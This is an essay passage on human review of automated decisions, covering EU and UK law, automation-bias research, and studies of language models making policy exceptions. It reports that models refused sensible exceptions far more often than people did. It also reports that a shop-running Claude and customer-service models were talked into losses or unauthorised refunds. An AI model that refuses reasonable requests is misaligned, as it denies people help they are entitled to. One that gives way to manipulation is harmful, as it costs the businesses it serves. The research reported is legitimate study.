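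But when assessors can change only the answers, not the result, some may record false answers to get the result they want. An assessor who believes a client needs a higher level could record that he cannot shower alone when he can, much as the hospital doctors Lipsky described misused the pre-admission list. Such workarounds help clients whose assessors are willing to lie, and they leave false records in the data the department uses to improve the algorithm. Letting assessors openly override the result, with a written reason, would be more honest and easier to check.

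Changing the algorithm can help the most people, as the pathway for motor neurone disease showed on a small scale, but it takes time. A rapid review of the priority system in June 2026 left out human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). The government has since announced an independent review of both the funding and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. Even a much better algorithm will occasionally be used on cases with important, unusual facts that it doesn't take into account.

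The remedies could work together. Delegates would correct wrong answers, specialists would decide rare and complex cases, and designers would change the algorithm when the same problem recurs. Whether assessors should also have an override depends on how often they are right when they disagree with the algorithm, which nobody has measured. The department could find out by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without applying it. Independent clinicians could then reassess a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which level the assessor chose. The sample should include people whom assessors would have moved down as well as up.

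## The legal right to human intervention

Australia's Senate voted to give aged-care assessors an override before anyone had measured how well they would use it. European lawmakers have similarly relied on human involvement for decades. France restricted fully automated decisions about people in 1978. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to have software alone make important decisions about them, with some exceptions. Such laws prevent wrong decisions only if the person who intervenes notices the errors and can correct them.

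### What Article 22 forbids and grants

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, software may make these decisions alone only if the person expressly consents, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. Although Article 22 describes a right, the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that it works as a ban in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody objects.

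An organisation that relies on consent or a contract to automate a decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

A right to human intervention does not include a right to an exception. Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer may do, so a reviewer with no more power than the Dutch benefits staff had could confirm the result.

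Article 22 also stops applying once a person genuinely takes part in the decision, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

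### Scores that somebody else relies on

Often one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In the case that led to the SCHUFA ruling, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor and said that the lenders made the decisions.

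On that view, Article 22 might have bound neither company, because SCHUFA had only calculated a score and the lender could point to an employee who had made the decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

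The same reasoning could apply to companies that score job applicants or tenants, but the Court did not say how strongly a client has to rely on the score. A lender that rejects 99% of low scorers clearly relies on it enough, while one that rejects 70% might not.

The ruling also places duties on the credit agency, whose staff can correct a debt recorded against the wrong person but cannot grant the loan. This makes the ruling more useful for system errors than for exceptions that arise because the system lacks a relevant fact. An applicant who has just started a well-paid job, for example, needs someone at the bank who can consider the new salary and change the decision.

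People also need to know what to contest. In a 2025 case about an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the Court held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite that, according to the campaign network EDRi (2026), would move it away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that national governments had dropped this rewrite from an early compromise draft. A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents those governments, still contained an explanatory passage that would make automation easier to justify by allowing a company to let software decide alone even if a human could have made the same decision. The governments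 agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has one too, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build and use "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. Unlike Article 22, it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight among the core duties of the system's provider, along with duties such as record-keeping and accuracy.

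Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. The article specifically names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

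Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, and Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation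 by national authorities. The law also replaced a separate duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough with a duty to take measures that support their learning.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since moved away from its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decision and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

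Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British version of the rent-supplement office could use payroll records to refuse claims automatically. If it also used disability records, it would need explicit consent, or a contract or law that met a further test of substantial public interest.

EU and British law both provide for human intervention, but EU law starts from a ban on some fully automated decisions. British law mostly relies on people to complain after the decision, so it doesn't help those who don't complain.

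The British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. The law does not otherwise define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

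Human involvement is presumably meaningful if a caseworker reads the file, phones the claimant and could reject the software's answer, but presumably not if she confirms 200 results an hour. Cases between these are harder to classify, and the classification matters because a meaningful review takes the decision outside these safeguards altogether. In both Britain and the EU, someone refused by a careless official can therefore have a weaker claim to reconsideration than someone refused by software.

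Lawmakers in many countries treat human involvement as the main safeguard for decisions made with AI. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points to growing doubts about this safeguard when reviewers lack training, time or knowledge of the context.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes the fullest case against such rules. Of the 41 policies it examines, some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

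Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency, or the company that sold it the algorithm, can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. If a decision goes badly wrong, the official may take the blame for software she did not choose and could not inspect.

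In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of his COMPAS risk score at sentencing because the developer kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed the use of such scores, partly because judges could disagree with them, and required a written warning about the tool's limitations. The court had no evidence that the warning would lead judges to give misleading scores less weight.

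Green's second objection would hold even if reviewers were fairly good. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 40 claims in every 1,000. Their office replaces them with software that wrongly refuses 100, and promises the public that staff will review every refusal. If the reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 claims are still wrongly refused, 10 more than before. But if the office would have bought the software anyway, the review prevents 50 wrongful refusals. The force of the objection therefore depends on whether a promise of oversight leads governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected.

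Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the algorithm. This would delay good systems as well as bad ones, although an agency could reuse evidence from a similar office.

### How often reviewers catch errors

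Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from medicine. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of software that advises people on decisions. Wrong advice made people 26% more likely to decide wrongly than if they had received no advice.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an automated system's errors than inexperienced ones do, but they can still miss many. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, about 80% of the radiologists' own ratings were right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced got 45%, even though they all could see the error in the image. However, the researchers planted the wrong ratings, and radiologists who use a system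 every day might learn when to distrust it.

In an online experiment with 292 participants, published in 2024, Anja Sele and Marina Chugunova tested the effect of letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations. Participants made predictions and could choose help from an algorithm or an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Those who could adjust its recommendations were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it than those who had to accept them. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and being able to adjust them reduced overall accuracy.

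The option to intervene made the algorithm more popular without improving the results, which is a small piece of evidence for Green's second objection. The experiment is weaker evidence about trained officials, because its participants had no special knowledge of the cases and so had little chance of recognising a bad recommendation.

Other experiments found less deference to software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, in which people made hypothetical decisions with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a negative stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It means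 a reviewer can let the software's biased results through while correcting the others.

The same pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, and nobody knows whether the effect would last.

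College admissions officers seem to have been especially independent of the software. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. A more favourable score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chance of admission.

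This shows that the officers did not rubber-stamp the scores, but not that they could tell a good score from a bad one. Someone who ignores the software entirely avoids its errors but also gets no benefit from it. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and nobody expected them to follow the score, so their position was very different from that of an official whose whole job is to confirm results.

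An official who reviews automated benefit decisions may also miss errors if the software is usually right. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reviewing benefit decisions is a different task, but if rarity has the same effect there, reviewers would miss a larger share of errors as the software improved.

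### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories. A clerk entered information about each person, including interview answers, and the software assigned a category that determined what help the person could get. People in the third category, about a third of the total, were eligible for very little. The clerk could change the category if it seemed wrong.

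Clerks overrode the computer's decision in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz. The explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected, though it does not prove that they are failing, because the software could be right. Suppose the software put 5% of people in the wrong category, or 50 in every 1,000. Clerks changed about six results per 1,000, so even if every change was a correction, they fixed no more than 12% of the errors. They could have caught most of the errors only if the software was wrong in about 1% of cases or fewer, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire.

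Some clerks may have influenced the result earlier, by how they asked questions or recorded answers. The override rate would not include this influence. Supervisors would not see it either, as with Australian assessors who alter answers to get the funding level they want.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have put the rules for profiling in an act of parliament rather than a ministerial regulation, and the government abolished the system the following year. Clerks could change the category the system calculated, but this had not prevented the system's problems. They accepted the calculated category more than 99% of the time, so under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court might well treat the calculation as the real decision.

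### The value of being heard

One can accept much of this evidence and still defend a right to human intervention. Helbing connects Article 22 with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, someone about to lose their home is owed a chance to explain and an answer from a person who has understood the explanation, even if the outcome stays the same.

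The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that those who judge others should themselves be liable to be judged, as they are in a democracy where anyone may end up in court. Software doesn't meet this condition because it can never be in the defendant's position. The argument is most persuasive for criminal trials and seems much weaker for a parking fine.

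People value a hearing for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students received goals for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke after the goal was final still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

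This supports the claim that being heard matters for reasons other than accuracy, but it also strengthens Green's warning. A hearing respects someone's dignity only if the listener could be persuaded. But if people feel better about a procedure after a conversation that cannot affect the outcome, an agency can make a bad system more acceptable by adding a sympathetic official who has no power to change decisions.

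The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he notes that human judgement can also be biased and hard to explain, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. When someone is refused because of a faulty formula, Huq's proposal would probably do more good than a right to a human decision, since correcting the formula also helps everyone who did not complain. It does much less for people who need hardship exceptions, because in those cases the prediction was not wrong.

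### When review is more than a formality

Reviewers are most likely to correct software if they have time, information of their own, authority to change the result and no penalty for disagreeing. The evidence for these conditions varies.

The value of information has the best support from real offices, because Allegheny County's well-informed screeners often made up for scores that were too low. But they also had time and experience, so nobody can say how much the information alone helped. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for that information. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

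Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's answer might help them stay independent. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI's findings, whether those findings were right or wrong. The method is therefore most useful where the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

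Human intervention almost by definition requires the authority to override a decision, as the Dutch call-centre workers' lack of it showed, but the Polish clerks had that authority and rarely used it. Australia's override bill would give assessors the authority without necessarily giving them more time or better information.

The evidence on review time is mostly indirect. Polish clerks blamed a lack of time, and laboratory research published in 2022 by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues suggests that extra time can help people move away from a wrong AI suggestion. No field trial has compared officials who had five minutes for a review with officials who had thirty.

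Extra paperwork can discourage officials from disagreeing with an automated system, even without a formal punishment. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 indicated that British immigration officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation from one Home Office tool, but not if they accepted it. Written reasons make overrides easier to check, but if only overrides require them, busy officials have an incentive to agree. An office could reduce this incentive by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

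Removing all accountability would probably be a mistake. In flight-simulator experiments published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants were students, and they had not been told that a supervisor would disapprove if they disagreed with the computer. The result suggests that offices should hold reviewers responsible for wrongly accepting the computer's decisions as well as for wrongly overriding them.

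The evidence for two of Article 14's other safeguards is more doubtful. In another simulator study, from 2000, the same group found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the computer had failed to report. Two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone. The AI Act's rule for remote identification may work better because it requires two separate checks, whereas the crews worked together.

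An office can also test its reviewers directly. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons among the X-rays that screeners inspect, which shows how many they miss and keeps them alert. A benefits office could add invented files with known errors to its reviewers' queue, as long as it removed them before anyone received a payment or a refusal. This would let the office estimate h, the share of real exceptions that reviewers catch, at least for the kinds of error it thought to include.

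## Language models asked to make exceptions

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could make exceptions instead of leaving them to a human reviewer. Companies increasingly let these models deal with customers under policies written in ordinary language. Whether a model grants sensible exceptions depends on how its developer trained it and what instructions the company gives it.

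### How a language model differs from a formula

The rent-supplement software uses only last month's income. If the cleaner sends a letter showing that the job has ended, the software can't use it. A language model can read the letter, relate it to the purpose of the supplement and, if the office has given it the authority, pay the claim. It doesn't need thousands of similar past claims, because its training text already contains a great deal about losing a job. In principle, it can therefore handle cases like Meehl's broken leg, in which the decisive fact is too rare for a formula to include.

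A language model needs to be given the facts that might justify an exception. A model that works through a chat window cannot visit a claimant's home and may be unable to check that a letter is genuine. It may also misread the policy.

One model may also decide every case, so if it is too strict or too easily persuaded, it treats everyone that way, whereas a harsh caseworker affects only her own clients. Much of the discretion passes to the people who train the model and write its instructions, as Bovens and Zouridis predicted for system designers. Unlike people who write a formula, these people may not know how strict their system is until they test it.

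### Ten policies, 303 people and 13 models

For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2026, first released in 2025), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to depart from it. Each scenario had six versions, which mostly ranged from a serious breach of the policy to a trivial one. In one scenario, a friend baking a birthday cake asks for flour and sets a $10 limit, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version.

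The researchers put the scenarios to 303 American adults. Each person saw all ten scenarios in one randomly chosen version, so about 50 people judged each version. The researchers also asked the same questions of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how many people agreed to depart from the policy in five of the versions.

| Policy | Situation | People who made the exception |
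|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Wait at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family earns $151 | 79.1% |
| Take back shirts only in their original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |

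The food-stamp question concerned speed. A family above the limit could still get benefits, but might wait up to 45 days for them.

The models nearly always refused. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. The models mostly refused both small and large breaches, while people's answers depended on the size of the breach. Only about one in ten people would deliver a pizza to someone 25 miles away.

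The models had to answer yes or no and could not refer the request to a person. The researchers discarded the few answers that began with any other word. Restricting the answers this way probably makes the models look more rigid than they would be in use. For example, when GPT-4o refused to buy the flour for $10.01, it suggested telling the friend about the price, which is close to what a sensible shopper would do, but the researchers counted its answer as a refusal.

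The people's answers are not necessarily correct either. The respondents were members of the public who had no budget or auditor to worry about, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow policy more closely. A real welfare counsellor may have no authority to pay a family that is a dollar over the limit. The evidence that the models are too rigid is strongest where nearly everyone agreed, as with the flour, and much weaker for the pizza, where two in five people gave the same answer as the models.

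### Ethical prompts and human explanations

The researchers first tried to get the models to make more exceptions by telling them to reason as a consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, as a deontologist, who asks what duty requires, or as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. The models still refused most exceptions. As a consequentialist, GPT-4o answered that spending the extra cent could upset the friend. As a deontologist, it cited a duty to follow the friend's instruction, and as a virtue ethicist, it described obedience as a sign of trustworthiness.

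The prompts probably failed because an ethical theory identifies relevant reasons without settling how much weight they deserve. Consequentialism makes the friend's feelings relevant, but somebody still has to judge that a missing cake matters more than a cent. A model that tends to refuse can generate a justification for refusing from any of the three theories. This explanation is a guess, because the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answers.

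Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. The average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, using either the yes or no alone or the yes or no with the person's explanation. After training with explanations, GPT-4o almost always bought the flour at $10.01, with the explanation "It's only a penny more". The table gives the average gap between each model's refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

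| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The last row is the most useful for an office that cannot foresee its exceptions. A model trained only on people's answers about flour, for example, also came closer to human judgement on loans and late essays. The models' refusal rates were closer to people's at the same levels of severity than when the levels were shuffled, so the models were responding to the size of the breach and had not simply become more lenient.

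DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. Their GPT-4o results support this, since training on 50 explained answers per scenario brought the model closer to people's decisions than training on 303 answers without explanations. Gemini is a counterexample, as it came slightly closer when trained on answers without explanations. The GPT-4o figures also cover only four or five scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the rest.

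Matching people's refusal rates is also an odd goal for an office. If 60% of people would deliver the pizza, a model that matches them perfectly delivers to only six out of ten customers at the same distance. A single system then reproduces the disagreement between people. The researchers largely removed this inconsistency by setting the fine-tuned models to always give their most likely answer. Each model then nearly always granted or nearly always refused a given request, and still refused far less often overall than the original models.

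Fine-tuning takes data and money, so Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried a longer prompt instead. Khan told the model to identify the user's goal, decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the results of following and breaking it, and then choose. In 19 of 20 scenarios, GPT-4o gave the answer Khan had set in advance, compared with 16 with only the plain question and 15 with an added instruction to think step by step.

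The longer prompt improved on the plain question by three scenarios, and Khan did not ask a group of people what they would do. In the one scenario marked wrong with the longer prompt, GPT-4o refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan calls this a successful failure because the model was right to be cautious. If so, the answer key was wrong, which makes the 95% score hard to interpret. Still, a company could easily test sorting rules into hard and soft on its own cases.

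### Tests of newer models

All 13 models in the flour experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and research published in 2026 has more mixed results. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on dilemmas from medicine, law, finance and national security. Professional codes in these fields contain exceptions. For example, a doctor may withhold information that would seriously harm the patient. The models' recommendations matched the codes 95.9% of the time. In the cases designed to test exceptions, the models made few mistakes, but they missed an exception that applied more often than they used one that did not.

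These models evidently don't refuse everything. But a doctor who uses an exception in the code is following the code, whereas the shirt company's policy doesn't cover shirts that arrive torn. The experiment shows that models can apply written exceptions, but reveals little about how they handle ones nobody foresaw. Three of the 12 models tested also graded the answers, without knowing which model had written each one.

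The same study found that models can also be too ready to make exceptions. When the researchers made some medical cases more serious, but not serious enough to allow a doctor to break confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models became more likely to recommend the wrong action, usually disclosure. Gemma 3 27B, an older Google model, kept to the code in 92.5% of answers about the milder cases and 30% of answers about the more serious ones. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models check conversations against written safety policies, found that a common mistake was to seize on a phrase that resembled an exception and overlook context showing that the exception did not apply.

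In *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), models handling returns could refer a case to a person, refund the customer fully or partly, offer a gift card or replacement, or refuse the request. The scenarios came from ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused", and simulated customers argued for what they wanted. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two models with downloadable weights each handled 400 scenarios. All four chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%.

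Some disagreement is reasonable, since people who read the same cases also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible. It is harder to excuse a model that gives different answers to the same case. In repeated scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 matched 69.5% of the time, and two runs of the least consistent model matched 28.6%. A customer's refund could depend on the run, just as a defendant's bail can depend on which magistrate is on duty.

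Small changes in the instructions also affected the models' decisions. Models told to be direct refused more returns than models told to be very helpful. A manager who adds "be very helpful" to a prompt just to make the model more polite may therefore unknowingly make it refuse fewer returns.

### Precedent, sympathy and the law of car accidents

The flour study treats people's flexibility as the standard. Two experiments at the University of Chicago compared models with federal judges, whose flexibility is more controversial.

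In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point). GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had, while the judges had followed sympathy and ignored precedent.

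Posner and Saran, in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, describe several attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, including asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. In a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this happens because models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, where judges present their decisions as the product of legal rules and leave out their other motives.

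The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a choice-of-law problem. After a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, a court in Wyoming or South Dakota must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. The court uses either a fixed rule or a flexible standard, depending on which state it sits in. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for federal judges.

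### Error or justice

On one reading, the judges got the law wrong. They had to choose between two states' laws, so a score of 52% is about chance. A person who sues after a crash is entitled to the law that applies, and a system that finds it every time is better at that task.

Posner and Saran offer the other reading in their first paper, arguing that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage with some amusement. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, and that few people think students make better judges than judges do. Posner made the same point in his lecture.

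The likeness to students is weak evidence. Students differ from judges in many ways besides wisdom, such as how recently they sat an exam on applying precedent. The judges' results in the war crimes case come from only about eight people per version, so a few unusual judges could have produced the pattern. And sympathy for a defendant has no obvious bearing on whether a lower court followed precedent. A judge who lets sympathy decide the appeal may be showing mercy or favouritism, but is not correcting a rule that has produced a bad result.

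A score near 50% in the accident experiment could come from carelessness or from a shared sense of justice. Suppose the law pointed to Kansas in half the versions and Nebraska in the other half, and every judge chose the state whose law seemed fairer to the injured person. They would all choose the same state and be legally correct half the time. Carelessness seems more likely for two reasons. According to Posner's lecture, judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts wrong. They also departed from the fixed rule as well as the flexible standard, even though only the standard invites discretion. They followed the rule somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

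The evidence therefore favours the model on technical questions such as which state's law applies. But neither experiment included a case for a hardship exception, where applying the law correctly would defeat its purpose. A departure from the law would be easiest to defend in such a case, and the experiments cannot show whether GPT-5 would have recognised one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and it treats this as a sign of accuracy. The result is certainly a sign of consistency, which would reduce the differences between judges that followed *Booker*. But when a case is a true exception, the judge who departs from the average may be the only one who recognized it, so closeness to the average does not establish that a model handles exceptions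 well.

A model may also answer consistently but differently from other models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on a question lawyers have argued about for decades. Five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better offer arrived and the other party could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A firm that asks only one model will get a consistent answer and may never learn that another model would have recommended the opposite.

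### Agents that customers can talk round

If rigid models harm people, a company might train its model to be more flexible. Customers would then have a reason to find out what persuades it. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded it into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, but manipulation remained a problem, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

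The shop's customers were playing, and the losses were small. Other researchers have measured how often users can pressure customer-service models into unauthorised refunds. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that a model that gives in less often to false claims also tends to accept fewer valid corrections. A company that measures only how many manipulators succeed could therefore improve its model's score by making it ignore everyone, including the customer whose shirt really did arrive torn. The study's remedy is to measure the two rates together, which separates a model's ability to judge claims from its general willingness to give way.

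Those rates correspond to h and f in the break-even condition. Suppose a model starts with the figures from the earlier example, and then people share a story online that persuades it to make exceptions, raising f from 10% to 40%. In 1,000 requests it makes 380 wrong exceptions instead of 95, for the same 40 right ones, so to break even, a right exception must do 9.5 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. A human clerk can also fall for a story, but may grow suspicious on hearing it for the tenth time that day. A model that treats each conversation separately has no memory of earlier requests unless the company gives it one.

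Customers can benefit without lying. In the experiment on Amazon's policy, Borkakoty and colleagues gave the simulated customers different personalities. Extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly more favourable results, and agreeable ones got slightly less favourable results. The correlations were tiny, none above 0.11, but they fit the old complaint that offices reward whoever makes a fuss.

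Grove and Meehl's advice to overrule a formula only for a clear, verifiable fact suits these models well. A refund model could make exceptions only when evidence outside the conversation supports the claim, such as the courier's photograph of a ripped parcel. Customers would find it much harder to raise f, and most people with a real complaint about a torn shirt could still get a refund. The requirement would exclude people whose hardship leaves no record.

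### Turning exceptions into finer rules

People who dislike both rigid and persuadable models may prefer a system that gives a simple command for each situation. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules are clear but give bad results in some cases, while standards fit each case but leave people unsure what is required. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would remove the need to choose between the two. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of situation-specific commands, called "micro-directives". For example, a driver might learn that the limit on this road, in this rain, is 47 miles an hour.

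On this view, an exception is a rule that nobody has written yet. If a model pays the supplement to one cleaner whose job has ended, it should pay everyone in that position, and the office can write the condition down. Two people with the same facts then get the same result, which answers the main complaint about discretion. A written condition also makes persuasion less useful, because a claimant has to show a listed fact instead of winning sympathy.

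The returns experiment offers modest support for this. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the models a definite rule for each ambiguity, the models' average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Clear rules should be easier to follow, though, so the increase is unsurprising, and it does not show that the rules were good.

The larger difficulty is setting the goal. Casey and Niblett leave this to lawmakers, who often choose vague words because they disagree. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) use the example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Whether the ban covers bicycles, ambulances or pushchairs depends partly on its purpose. They argue that identifying the purpose requires a value judgement, which data on how people use the word "vehicle" cannot settle. A machine that decides whether each pushchair may enter would be making that judgement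 for the park.

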